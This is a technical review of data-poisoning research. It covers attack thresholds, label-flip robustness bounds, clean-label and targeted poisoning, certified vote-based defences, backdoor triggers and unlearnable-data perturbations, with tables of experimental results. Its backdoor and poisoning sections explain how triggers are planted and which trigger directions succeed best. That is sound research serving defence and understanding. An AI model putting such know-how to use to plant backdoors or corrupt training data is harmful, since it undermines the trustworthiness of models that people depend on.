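A task can be vulnerable to less poison than τ, because τ is the threshold for one target model, and another target that makes the same errors may have a lower threshold. For the two Gaussian classes with means of ±2 and the boundary fixed at 0, a target weight of −1 has a threshold of about 650%, so the attacker would have to insert more than six examples for every clean one. A target weight of −0.01 misclassifies the same inputs, but its threshold is only 3.6%. The attacker can lower the threshold further by choosing a negative weight even closer to 0, as long as the constraint set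 allows points far enough from the boundary. At −0.01, the best poison already lies about 128 from it.

Greater separation between the classes raises the threshold τ for a target weight of a given size. With a target weight of −0.01, τ is 1.8% for means of ±1 and 7.3% for means of ±4, because clean examples further from the boundary pull harder against a reversed classifier. But the constraint set determines how small a weight the attacker can aim for, so the same two factors matter as in Theorem 5.7.

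Experiments on all ten handwritten digits also show that an attacker can do harm without reaching the target. Lu and colleagues created a target by directly altering the weights of a logistic regression model, which lowered its accuracy from 92% to 21%. For these weights, the two-class formula gives a threshold of 115%, while the formula they proved for several classes gives roughly 29%. Yet with a poisoning ratio of only 10%, their attack lowered accuracy by 64 of the 71 points, and with 3% it lowered accuracy by 23.

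Those attacks could use pixel values outside the range of real images. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to the range of the clean data, the loss of accuracy at a ratio of 10% fell from 64 to 27 points. Restricting the poison's values thus protected the model more than the threshold did.

For neural networks, reaching the threshold is still necessary but may not be sufficient, since the poison also has to cancel the gradients in the earlier layers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on particular target weights is a limitation. But a defender can compute τ from the clean data and the target alone, without running an attack. Xu and colleagues likewise use only information from a clean model to rank test examples by how hard they are to poison.

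### Counting label flips for a single prediction

The bounds so far concern overall error. Gupta and colleagues looked for similar limits on targeted attacks that only flip labels. Their attacker knows that the victim uses a halfspace but not how the victim trains it.

The robustness *r* of a prediction is the smallest number of training labels an attacker must flip so that some halfspace fits every training label and gives the test example the label the attacker wants. This equals the smallest number of original training examples misclassified by any halfspace that gives the test example that label, because the attacker can flip the labels of exactly the misclassified examples.

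Since computing *r* exactly is NP-hard, Gupta and colleagues bound it from above and below. For the lower bound, they split the training set into small parts and solve each one exactly with mixed-integer programming, which is optimisation where some variables must be whole numbers. A halfspace that makes *r* mistakes on the whole dataset makes at least the minimum number on each part, so the sum of these minimums can't exceed *r*. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* applies the same kind of optimisation to a wider range of attacks.

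The upper bound on *r* comes from adding many copies of the test example with the desired label to the training data, training a classifier, and counting its mistakes on the original training data. If the classifier gives the test example the desired label, this count is at least *r*.

The next table shows averages for five of their fifteen datasets. The success rate is how often a victim trained on the flipped labels made the prediction the attacker wanted.

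| Dataset | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper bound as share of training set | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4 or 0 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 11 | 0.8% | 17% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 3.2% | 33% |
| Clothing images, pullover or shirt | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 | 12.9% | 98% |
| Emo (text) | 11,678 | 560 | 2,153 | 18.4% | 97% |
| Loan prediction | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 31.7% | 93% |

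In the most striking case, Gupta and colleagues found a handwritten 0 for which flipping two of the 1,404 labels was enough for some halfspace to fit all the labels and classify the image as a 4. For most predictions, though, the upper and lower bounds are far apart. On the census data, the median lower bound was zero, while 5% of the test examples had a lower bound above 500.

The figures are hard to interpret as a measure of security, because *r* depends on which halfspaces exist, not on which one the victim's learner will choose. It can be too low when a test example lies in the gap between two separable classes. Some halfspace may already fit the training data perfectly and mislabel the example, so *r* is zero, but training may still choose a halfspace that labels it correctly. This may explain why flipping about eleven labels in the digits dataset worked only 17% of the time.

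*r* can also overestimate the number of flips an attacker needs. Suppose a test example coincides with ten identical training examples. A halfspace must give all of them the same label, so a perfect fit requires the attacker to flip all ten. But a learner that minimises mistakes would adopt the flipped label after six flips, when it becomes the majority. A positive lower bound on *r* therefore doesn't guarantee that fewer flips than the bound are harmless.

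The second problem affects comparisons between easy and hard tasks, because a noisy task can appear more robust than a clean one. Where the classes overlap, every halfspace misclassifies some examples, and *r* counts all of them, even though the attacker needn't flip those labels to change an ordinary learner's prediction. For SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, the upper bound averaged 1,758 flips, or 25% of the training set, when the classifier used word counts. IP-Relabel, an earlier method that uses the victim's model and loss, produced sets of only 67 flips on average, about 1% of the training set. When Gupta and colleagues trained a classifier with those smaller sets of labels flipped, it made the desired prediction 61% of the time.

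## Proofs about a single prediction

To lower a model's overall accuracy, an attacker needs one poisoned training set that makes the model misclassify many test examples. An attacker who wants one particular mistake can use the whole poisoning budget to cause it, and can poison the training set differently for each target. Theorists therefore call a test example vulnerable if some permitted change to the training set would make the model misclassify it. The share of vulnerable examples can be large even when no single attack causes more than a few of them to be misclassified.

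Suppose ten rare inputs each make up 1% of the clean data, their labels are unrelated, and one common input makes up the other 90%. The attacker can replace 1% of the training set. An indiscriminate attacker can't force the best learner's error above about 2%, which is the 2η from the worst-case proofs. A targeted attacker who knows which rare input matters can give most of its copies the wrong label. This works for any of the ten, so 10% of the test examples are vulnerable.

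### Poison with correct labels

*Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who can add any number of examples but must label them all correctly. It assumes that some rule in the learner's class fits the clean data perfectly. The poison can hardly change the overall error, because a rule that fits the poisoned set also fits the clean sample, and any rule that fits a large clean sample does well on new data. But many rules may fit, and the attacker can influence which one the learner picks.

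For example, let each input be a number between 0 and 1, let each rule label one interval positive, and suppose that every input is actually negative. One learner outputs the longest interval that contains no training example. For any new input, the attacker can add negative examples to all the other gaps until the gap around that input is the longest. Every new input is therefore vulnerable, although the learner's error on clean data is tiny. Another learner outputs the shortest interval that covers the positive examples. Correctly labelled poison can only extend this interval over inputs that are positive, so it cannot cause new errors.

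For halfspaces in two or more dimensions, no learner can solve the problem if there is no margin. The proof is easiest to picture in three dimensions. The inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the true boundary is a plane at distance ½ from the centre, which cuts the sphere in a circle. The clean examples all lie on this circle and are positive, while the side of the plane that contains the centre is negative. Given a target on the circle, the attacker draws a second circle of the same size that touches the first only at the target, and adds negative examples along the rest of it. These labels are correct because that part of the second circle lies on the negative side.

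The learner now has a positive circle and a negative circle that touch at one point. The boundary could equally run through the negative circle, with the positive examples as the poison, in which case the target would be negative. No learner can do better than guess the target's label, however large the sample. Without poison the task is trivial, because every clean example is positive.

A margin γ makes protection possible because the learner can divide the input space into cells narrower than γ, so that the boundary never crosses a cell that contains clean data. All correctly labelled examples in such a cell, clean or planted, have the same label. The learner gives each new input the label of any training example in its cell. It can err only in cells with no training example, and an attacker who planted correctly labelled examples there would help it.

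The number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension, and so does the number of training examples needed. For γ = 0.1 and a target of 5% vulnerable examples, Blum and colleagues' formula gives about 15,000 training examples in two dimensions and 5 trillion in ten. For two dimensions they found a better algorithm, which searches for the boundary's direction by repeated halving and needs a sample that grows only about as fast as log(1/γ). In high dimensions, no learner can avoid exponential growth in the number of examples. With a margin of about 0.06 and the same 5% target, their lower bound is about 250 examples in 1,000 dimensions but 2.7 billion in 3,072, the number of colour values in a 32-by-32-pixel photograph.

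A support vector machine can need exponentially many training examples to resist an attacker who adds just one. In Blum and colleagues' construction, the negative class is a single point and the positive class is spread evenly over half a sphere. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly perpendicular, so the target has no close neighbours among the positive training examples. The attacker adds one point near the target but just across the true boundary, with its correct negative label. The support vector machine maximizes the margin between the classes, and because the nearest positive examples are far away, its boundary moves well past the target. In 3,072 dimensions, more than 5% of test examples stay vulnerable unless the training set has at least 690 million examples.

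These results are compatible with Talwar's guarantee for overall error because the dense pancake condition allows a small share of exceptions in each direction. An attacker who knows the target can turn the boundary towards a direction in which the target is an exception.

### A limited share of the training set

The exponential sample requirement arises when the attacker can add unlimited poison. If the attacker can add at most *t* correctly labelled examples, Blum and colleagues showed that a sample of order *Vt*/ε is enough, up to logarithmic factors, where *V* is the VC dimension and ε is the share of vulnerable examples. For halfspaces, this sample size grows only in proportion to the dimension.

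*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) also lets the attacker use incorrect labels. The attacker sees the training set and the target, then replaces a share η of the examples with any others it chooses. If some rule in the class fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is of order *Vη*.

The learner that achieves this divides *N* training examples into about 7η*N* parts, trains a model on each part and takes a majority vote. The attacker can affect at most η*N* parts, or a seventh of them, so changing the vote on a target requires at least 5/14 of the models (½ − 1/7) to be wrong about it already. If each model has an average error of *e*, at most a fraction 2.8*e* of the test examples can meet this condition. Each part has about 1/(7η) examples, and a good learner's error is about *V* divided by the number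 of examples, so *e* is about 7*Vη* and the bound is about 20*Vη*.

The ten rare inputs show why no learner can improve on the order of *Vη*. A class with VC dimension *V* can label *V* inputs independently. If each rare input makes up about a share η of the data, the attacker needs to corrupt only the one being predicted. A richer class of rules therefore raises the lower bound on error here, whereas it didn't raise Kearns and Li's bound of η/(1 − η) on overall error, because there the attacker had to choose one rare input in advance.

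For halfspaces in 3,072 dimensions and a target error of 5%, the tolerated share is therefore of order 0.0016%, which is less than one example in a training set of 50,000. With a margin it rises to order εγ², as it did for Kearns and Li's batches, or about 25 examples in 50,000 for γ = 0.1, before constants. (These guarantees are for a vote among many halfspaces. If the learner has to output a single halfspace, the best bound that Hanneke and colleagues proved is of order *d*³η.)

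### Noisy labels and random choices

Poisoning does much more harm if no rule fits the clean data perfectly. The simplest case is a single input whose label is the toss of a fair coin, which nobody can predict more than half the time. Suppose a learner sees 10,000 tosses and predicts whichever side came up more often. The number of heads typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, so an attacker who knows the next toss and can change 100 of the recorded ones can nearly always make the learner predict the wrong side. Poisoning 1% of the data therefore raises the error from 50% to 98%.

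Any deterministic learner has this weakness. As the coin's bias goes from all tails to all heads, the learner's prediction must switch at some point. At the bias where it is equally likely to predict heads or tails, a small number of changes to the data can change the prediction. Hanneke and colleagues used this to prove that an attacker who can change a share of the data of order 1/√*N*, up to logarithmic factors, can force a deterministic learner to at least about twice the error of the best rule. Their deterministic learner guarantees an error of at most a constant multiple of the best rule's error, plus a term of order *Vη*.

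They left open whether random choices would help. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved that random choices do help. For the coin, the learner draws a random sample of about 1/η tosses and takes the majority. At η = 1%, the sample has 101 tosses, and the attacker has changed about one of them on average. One changed toss affects the result only if the vote is as close as possible, which happens about 8% of the time. The error therefore rises from 50% to about 58%, instead of to 98%.

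For richer classes, a small random sample gives a less stable answer. The learner instead draws a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the rule's error rate on the training set rises. A little poison changes these probabilities only slightly. Chornomaz and colleagues showed that this learner's error exceeds that of the best rule by at most the order of √(*Vη*), up to logarithmic factors.

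No learner can do much better, as the coin example shows. A learner that does well on clean data must usually predict heads when the chance of heads is at least √η above one half, and usually tails when it is at least √η below. Its probability of predicting heads must rise most of the way from 0 to 1 between those two points, so for some bias between them, shifting the bias by η changes the prediction with a probability of order √η. The attacker picks a coin with that bias. More data does not help, because for every learner some fixed distribution allows this much damage at infinitely many sample sizes.

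The learner's random choices needn't be secret. Suppose the learner would predict heads with probability 50% on clean data and 58% after the best attack. It can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and predict heads whenever the number is below that probability. An attacker who sees the number gains only if it falls between 0.50 and 0.58, which happens 8% of the time.

Label noise makes targeted attacks much more damaging. When *Vη* is 0.1%, the worst-case error is of order 0.1% if some rule fits the clean data, but the extra error is of order 3% if none does. But the constants are loose. The explicit upper bound of Chornomaz and colleagues is below 100% only when *Vη* is under about four in a million, and their lower bound is √(*Vη*)/36.

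### The lethal dose conjecture

VC dimension is a property of a class of rules, so it is the same for every task the class can learn and for every test example. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a measure specific to the task and the target test example. Let *n* be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can predict the target's most likely label with reasonable reliability. They conjecture that no defence can withstand more than about *N*/*n* insertions and removals in a training set of *N* examples.

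The reasoning is that learning the task takes a sample of about *n* examples. If *N*/*n* of the *N* training examples are poisoned, a sample of that size contains one poisoned example on average, so it no longer reliably shows what the clean data look like. With 50,000 training examples, a prediction that takes 500 clean examples to learn would tolerate about 100 poisoned ones, and one that takes 5,000 would tolerate about ten. These figures hold only up to a constant factor. No poison can affect a learner that always answers "cat", so the conjecture also has to exclude learners that ignore the data.

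Wang and colleagues analysed three kinds of task:

- In "bijection uncovering", there are *K* inputs and *K* labels, and the learner has to find out which label belongs to which input. This resembles a task with a perfect feature extractor, which already groups the images by class and only lacks the names. Learning takes on the order of *K* examples, and an attack takes on the order of *N*/*K*.
- In "instance memorisation", *M* inputs have unrelated labels, so the learner has to see the target itself. Learning takes on the order of *M* examples, and an attack takes on the order of *N*/*M*.
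- In the Gaussian case, each of *K* classes is a round Gaussian with the same spread. Learning takes at least the order of *K*/Δ examples, and an attack of order *N*Δ/*K* is always enough.

Here Δ depends on how much closer the target lies to the centre of its own class than to the next centre. It is the total variation distance between two Gaussians whose centres are that far apart, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two. With ten classes and 50,000 examples, a target closer to its own centre by one standard deviation has a Δ of 0.38, so the attack takes on the order of 1,900 examples. If the difference is only a tenth of a standard deviation, it takes about 200. Δ can't exceed 1, so more separation eventually stops adding protection. The limit is 5,000 examples, which is enough to replace a whole class.

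### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A defence that tolerates about *N*/*n* poisoned examples already existed. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into *k* parts, trains a neural network on each and combines their predictions by vote. A hash of each example's content alone determines its part, so adding or removing an example changes only one part and at most one vote.

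This gives a certificate for each prediction. If the winning class leads the runner-up by *g* votes, an attacker has to change at least *g*/2 votes to overturn the result, because each vote moved from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. With 1,200 networks, 900 votes for "seven" and 200 for "one", the prediction is safe against any 349 insertions or removals, and against 350 if ties go to "seven". Replacing an example counts as two changes. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, so it is useful only if the prediction was correct.

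If each part has *n* of the *N* training examples and the networks agree reasonably well, the number of changes the vote tolerates is a fixed fraction of the number of parts, *N*/*n*. For instance, with 100 parts of 500 examples each and a vote of 80 to 20, it tolerates about 30 changes.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At least half the test images had a correct prediction that was certified to withstand the number of insertions and removals in the last column of the table.

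| Dataset | Parts | Examples per part | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Certified attack size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

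A network can learn to read digits fairly well from 50 examples, but it still classifies photographs poorly after 1,000. As a share of the training set, the best certificate for digits is almost fifty times larger than the one for photographs. Dividing the training set into more parts raises the highest possible certificate, which is *k*/2 for *k* parts, but gives each network less to learn from. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 worsened both accuracy and the certificates.

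If an attacker can only flip labels, the images can still be trusted, so every network can first learn features from all of them and use its own part of the training data only for the labels. With 1,000 parts, this method reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified half the test images against 392 flips. Telling ones from sevens takes few labels because the images already form two groups without them. On this task, Levine and Feizi could certify every correct prediction, 95.5% of the total, against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels.

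Several later papers build on the method. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets each example contribute to several networks according to a fixed plan, which gives stronger certificates. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the vote to graphs of linked items, where each link or label goes into exactly one part. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificates also cover backdoors, provided the attacker's trigger doesn't fool a model trained on clean data.

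All these certificates are cautious because they assume that a single poisoned example in a network's part of the training data gives the attacker control of its vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) shows that stronger guarantees can be proved by analysing the networks themselves to calculate how many flipped labels each can withstand.

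### Better learners, and doubts about *N*/*n*

If the conjecture is right, a stronger defence requires a learner that needs fewer examples. Wang and colleagues tried this by training on automatically altered copies of the images. The networks then reached their earlier accuracy with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as much on traffic signs. When the researchers increased the number of parts to match, the tolerated attack size roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on traffic signs, at a similar certified accuracy.

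Wang and colleagues also used the conjecture in the opposite direction, to infer a learner's efficiency from a defence's robustness. A defence based on nearest neighbours had much larger certificates than the vote on CIFAR-10 when low accuracy was acceptable, so according to the conjecture it must contain a more efficient learner. They built a simple classifier from the same image features and used it in place of the neural networks, and the vote became about as robust as the nearest-neighbour defence. Blum and colleagues had proved a related fact for correctly labelled poison. If a deterministic learner's share of vulnerable examples shrinks to zero as the clean sample grows, the learner needs only on the order of 1/ε clean examples to reach an error of ε, while many standard learners need an extra logarithmic factor.

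The experiments confirm that a more efficient learner gives larger certificates, which largely follows from how the vote works. They can't confirm that no other defence does better, which is the harder half of the conjecture.

For noisy labels, that half seems too pessimistic. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, it takes about 4,100 clean tosses to predict "heads" with 90% reliability, so in a record of 50,000 tosses *N*/*n* is only about 12. But heads will lead by about 1,000, so an attacker has to change about 500 tosses to overturn the majority. The ratio of 500 to 12 grows without limit as the coin becomes fairer, so the two numbers differ by more than a constant factor. The Gaussian result doesn't rule out the same gap when classes overlap heavily, since it only shows that *n* is *at least* of order *K*/Δ.

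Suya and colleagues also object that *n*, a property of the best possible learner, is usually unknown and hard to estimate, and that constant factors matter in practice. They add that the conjecture lets the attacker remove training examples and mount a separate attack on each target. An indiscriminate attacker who can only insert examples has to use the same poison against every target, and poison that works against one test example may have no effect on another.

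In support, they note that a vote among 500 networks certifies none of the CIFAR-10 test images against 250 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the training set, while the best indiscriminate attack they cite had to poison 3% to lower an ordinary network's accuracy from 95% to 81%. This comparison is weaker than it looks because 250 is half of 500, so only a unanimous vote could have certified an image against that many poisoned examples, however robust the data.

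In a more convincing experiment, they allowed poisoned images of ones and sevens to have pixel values up to ten times the normal maximum. The poisoning then raised a support vector machine's error by 15.6 points instead of 2.4, although the clean data and *n* were the same. So for a given learner, the damage depends heavily on what the attacker can insert, which *n* doesn't measure.

### Turning a rare failure into a likely one

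The coin example has a far more general version. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, considered any deterministic learner and any test example. Training sets vary by chance, and with some probability *p* the learner draws a clean training set that leads it to misclassify the target. The attacker sees the whole training set and replaces some of its *N* examples, always with correctly labelled ones. Replacing about

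√(*N*/2) · (√ln(1/*p*) + √ln(1/*q*))

examples is enough to raise the probability of failure from *p* to 1 − *q*.

The proof uses concentration of measure, the tendency of a quantity that depends a little on each of many independent draws to stay close to its average. For any training set *S*, let *f*(*S*) be the smallest number of examples one must replace to make the learner misclassify the target. Replacing one example changes *f* by at most 1. By McDiarmid's inequality, the probability that *f* is at least *b* below its average *a* is at most e^(−2*b*²/*N*), and the same bound holds for *f* being at least *b* above *a*.

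1. The learner fails without any attack exactly when *f* = 0, which means that *f* is *a* below its average. So *p* is at most e^(−2*a*²/*N*), and *a* is at most √(*N*/2)·√ln(1/*p*).
2. Choose *b* = √(*N*/2)·√ln(1/*q*). The probability that *f* reaches *a* + *b* is then at most *q*.

Except with probability *q*, the attacker therefore needs fewer than *a* + *b* replacements, which gives the formula. (Mahloujifar and colleagues state a budget of √(*N*·ln(1/(*pq*))), which is the same when *p* = *q* and slightly larger otherwise.)

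With 50,000 training examples and *p* = *q* = 1%, the formula gives about 680 replacements, or 1.4% of the data. That is enough to make a prediction that fails once in a hundred training runs fail 99 times in a hundred. If the prediction originally fails once in a million runs, the attacker needs about 930 replacements. This is only 37% more for a failure that was ten thousand times rarer, because the formula depends on *p* through the square root of its logarithm.

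The bound is reasonably close in the one case worked out above. For the fair coin with 10,000 tosses, *p* is ½ and the attack left *q* at about 2.3%. The formula gives 196 replacements, but 100 were enough.

The probability *p* is specific to one test example and isn't the model's error rate. A classifier with 1% error may get the same 1% of inputs wrong after every training run and almost never fail on the rest. Later experiments show that measured vulnerability does differ widely between test examples. For the formula to reach 5,000 replacements, a tenth of the data, *p* would have to be about 10⁻³⁷⁷. An easy task can produce a value this small. If the target sits in a large, compact group of examples with the same label, far from everything else, a majority vote among its neighbours fails only if the training set happens to contain almost none of that group. If that can never happen, *p*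 is zero and the theorem gives no bound.

The same must be true of a partition vote that tolerates a fixed share of the data. The number of poisoned examples it is certified to withstand grows in proportion to *N*, while the size of the attack grows only as √*N*. So on any prediction the vote protects, the chance of failure on clean data has to shrink exponentially as the training set grows.

The theorem shows that suitable replacements exist, but finding them could mean searching an enormous number of training sets. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives versions of such attacks that run in polynomial time, as long as the original chance of failure isn't negligibly small. An attacker would still need to see the whole training set and be able to overwrite any part of it, which someone who only sends emails to a spam filter can't do.

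## Backdoors and shortcuts: when the attacker's pattern is itself easy to learn

In most of the attacks discussed so far, poisoned and clean examples have conflicting labels for the same kind of input. A backdoor attack avoids this conflict. Alongside the original task, the model also learns a much simpler one, outputting the attacker's chosen label whenever a planted pattern, called the trigger, appears.

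A wide gap between the clean classes does not necessarily prevent a backdoor, because the gap only separates inputs without the trigger. The model can resist the backdoor only if the training data includes clean examples that contradict the attacker's rule, and there may not be any.

### A feature that never varies

Suppose each input has two features. The first, *x*₁, is *m* for positive examples and −*m* for negative ones. The second, *x*₂, is 0 in every clean example, like a corner pixel that is always black. A learner minimises the hinge loss for the score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The clean examples don't affect *w*₂, because they always multiply it by 0.

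The attacker now adds a positive example whose second feature is *t* and labels it negative. With *w*₁ = 1/*m* and *w*₂ = −2/*t*, clean positive examples score 1, clean negative examples score −1, and the poisoned example scores 1 − 2 = −1, which matches its false label. Every training example has zero loss. The classifier makes no mistakes on clean data but misclassifies every positive input that has the trigger.

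One poisoned example is enough here, no matter how many clean ones there are, because any rule with zero loss has to fit it. Moving the classes further apart doesn't help either, since *w*₂ is −2/*t* for every value of *m*.

The clean data can counteract the attack if their second feature varies. Suppose it varies independently of the class, with a standard deviation of σ. The same weights then add noise with a standard deviation of 2σ/*t* to every clean score. If σ equals *t*, about 31% of the clean examples end up on the wrong side, so training favors a smaller *w*₂. If σ is a tenth of *t*, the noise is harmless.

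### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021) generalised this idea in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They defined memorisation capacity as the largest number *k* of separate sets of inputs that a learner could label in all 2^*k* possible ways while still agreeing with the true rule on clean data with probability 1. This capacity depends on the true rule, the clean distribution, the learner's class of rules and the inputs the attacker may use, and it never exceeds the VC dimension.

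If some rule fits the clean data perfectly and the learner picks a rule with the fewest training mistakes, a backdoor is possible exactly when the capacity, counted over the sets of inputs that permitted triggers can produce, is at least 1. A capacity of *k* allows *k* backdoors at once.

For halfspaces on data that fill only *s* of *d* dimensions, the capacity is at least *d* − *s*. If images of 784 pixels varied in only 100 independent directions, an attacker could plant at least 684 backdoors. But the capacity is zero if the clean data fill a convex region and inputs with the trigger must stay inside it, because any halfspace other than the correct one would misclassify some clean data.

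Clean data that fill the whole space don't always rule out a backdoor. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the true label changes once, but the learner can use rules that change the label up to 21 times. Fitting the true label takes one change and each memorised point takes two more, so the capacity is at least 10. In both this example and the halfspace one, a simpler original task leaves more capacity for a backdoor if the learner's class of rules stays the same.

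The attack needs on the order of (*V* + ln(1/δ))/ε poisoned examples, where *V* is the VC dimension, ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail and δ is the allowed probability of failure. This is the usual sample complexity, applied to the attacker's task. It doesn't depend on the number of clean examples, so the poisoned share of the training set can shrink toward zero as clean data is added.

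A wide margin can even help the attacker. Manoj and Blum showed that an attacker who knows nothing about the clean data can use a trigger in a random direction if *d* is at least of order *s*·ln(*s*/δ)/γ². Ignoring constants, for *s* = 10 and δ = 5%, this requires about 5,300 dimensions at a margin of 0.1 and 1,300 at 0.2. A random direction overlaps slightly with the directions in which the clean data vary, and a wide margin keeps this overlap from causing mistakes on clean inputs.

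But a margin can also make an attack detectable. If the trigger is shorter than the margin, a positive example and its triggered copy lie close together, yet the first needs a score of at least 1 and the second a score of at most −1. Meeting both requirements takes a weight vector at least twice as long as the clean data require. If the margin is known and the weights are limited accordingly, the learner can't fit a sufficiently poisoned training set. In the two-feature example, this exposes any trigger with *t* below *m*.

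### How the clean data spread along the trigger

Real features are rarely constant, and *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) measures how much resistance a given spread provides. It considers an attacker who shifts a fixed share of the training inputs by the same trigger and relabels them. It defines the attack as successful if, as the training set grows, the poisoned model's error on both clean and triggered inputs falls as fast as a clean model's error would.

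For Gaussian classes, the most effective trigger of a given length points in the direction along which the clean data vary least. Its squared length must be of order ln *n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. Going from a thousand examples to a million doubles ln *n*, so the trigger needs to be only about 1.4 times as long. If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds, as in the two-feature example. Wang, Kundu and colleagues suggest that this explains why triggers too faint for people to see can work on images, which typically vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels.

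They also ran a two-dimensional simulation, where the error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger was perpendicular to the line between the classes. This was also the direction with the least spread, so the simulation can't separate the two explanations. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. They proved for the squared loss that the direction of least variance is best for the attacker, and found the same pattern in a neural network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs.

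They also qualify an observation by Wang, Kundu and colleagues that longer triggers are more effective. That holds if the trigger is equally strong in training and at test time, but if the test-time trigger is fixed, strengthening the training trigger eventually weakens the attack. In the two-feature example, a training trigger of 4 leads to *w*₂ = −0.5, so a test-time trigger of 1 lowers a positive score only from 1 to 0.5.

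Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved a model with two Gaussian classes exactly, so we can calculate how much class separation helps. For a linear classifier trained with the squared loss, and a trigger perpendicular to the line between the classes, the attack's success depends on the poisoned share multiplied by the square of the trigger's length, with length measured in standard deviations of the clean data along the trigger. The next table applies their formula for small poisoned shares to an attacker who poisons 1% of the positive class, or 0.5% of the training set.

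| Distance of class averages from the boundary, in standard deviations | Clean accuracy | Trigger length for 50% success | Trigger length for 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 10.0 | 25.2 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 12.6 | 23.2 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 13.4 | 20.4 |

As the classes move further apart, the trigger length needed for a 50% success rate rises slightly but never exceeds 14.2. The length needed for a 90% success rate falls. When the classes are well separated, the scores of triggered inputs vary less relative to their average, so once the average crosses the boundary, most of the inputs do too. In all these cases, the poison leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged.

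If an attacker poisons a share of the data 100 times smaller, the trigger for a linear classifier has to be ten times as long. In a version of the model that learns its own features, as neural networks do, the trigger has to be only about three times as long. Seddik and Seddik confirmed on handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10 that attacks on networks that learn features need weaker triggers than attacks on networks with frozen features.

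### Perturbations that ruin a whole dataset

An easy pattern can also damage the original task. Some image owners want to stop others from training on their pictures, so they slightly alter every image before publishing it and leave the labels correct. A network trained on this "unlearnable" data does well on the altered images but fails on ordinary ones.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, looked for what the methods have in common. They subtracted the original CIFAR-10 images from the altered ones and trained a linear model to predict the class from the difference alone. The model classified between 91.5% and 100% of the training examples correctly, depending on the method, compared with 49.9% for the clean images. The perturbations were therefore far easier to classify than the photographs. A network can use this shortcut to fit the training data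 while learning little about what a cat looks like, and the shortcut is missing from the test images.

To test whether separability alone could cause the damage, they generated linearly separable perturbations without using the images. The next table gives the test accuracy of the same type of network before and after they added these perturbations to the training data.

| Dataset | Classes | Trained on clean images | Trained on perturbed images |
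|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 10 | 96.2% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.7% | 13.5% |
| ImageNet subset | 100 | 79.7% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 74.8% | 9.0% |

High clean accuracy did not protect the network. On house numbers, the easiest of the four tasks by that measure, its accuracy fell below the 10% expected from guessing.

Even a modest number of clean images, however, makes the shortcut almost harmless. When Yu and colleagues perturbed 80% of CIFAR-10, accuracy was 86.3%, about the same as the 86.5% from training on the clean fifth alone. The network learned nothing useful from the perturbed images, but they didn't prevent it from learning from the clean ones. The clean images have to come from the same class as the perturbed ones, though. When the researchers perturbed every image in one class and none in the rest, accuracy fell to 2.7% on that class and stayed at 94.7%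 on the others.

Perturbations can work without being linearly separable. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) tested "autoregressive" perturbations, in which each pixel's change depends on those of its neighbours. A linear model could fit only 39.6% of them, compared with 53.9% of clean images, yet they lowered a network's test accuracy from 94.4% to 13.8%. How easy a shortcut is to learn therefore depends on the learner as well as the data. A simple two-layer convolutional network can separate these perturbations, so they are still easy for the kind of model under attack.

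Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tried removing the most predictive directions in a linear model. For one set of linearly separable perturbations, this raised accuracy from 25.8% to 88.0%, strong evidence that the shortcut caused the damage. The method did not help against autoregressive perturbations.

The ruined networks had often also learned something about the original task. When the researchers kept a network's features and retrained only its last layer on 5,000 clean images, accuracy reached 70% for one method, compared with 36% for a network with random features.

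Backdoored examples are usually easy to learn, which gives defenders a way to find them. According to *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), models generally fit poisoned examples more easily than clean ones, so most of the examples with the lowest loss after training are poisoned. But some clean examples have equally low loss, so a filter based on loss alone would remove them too.

### A near-constant number of documents

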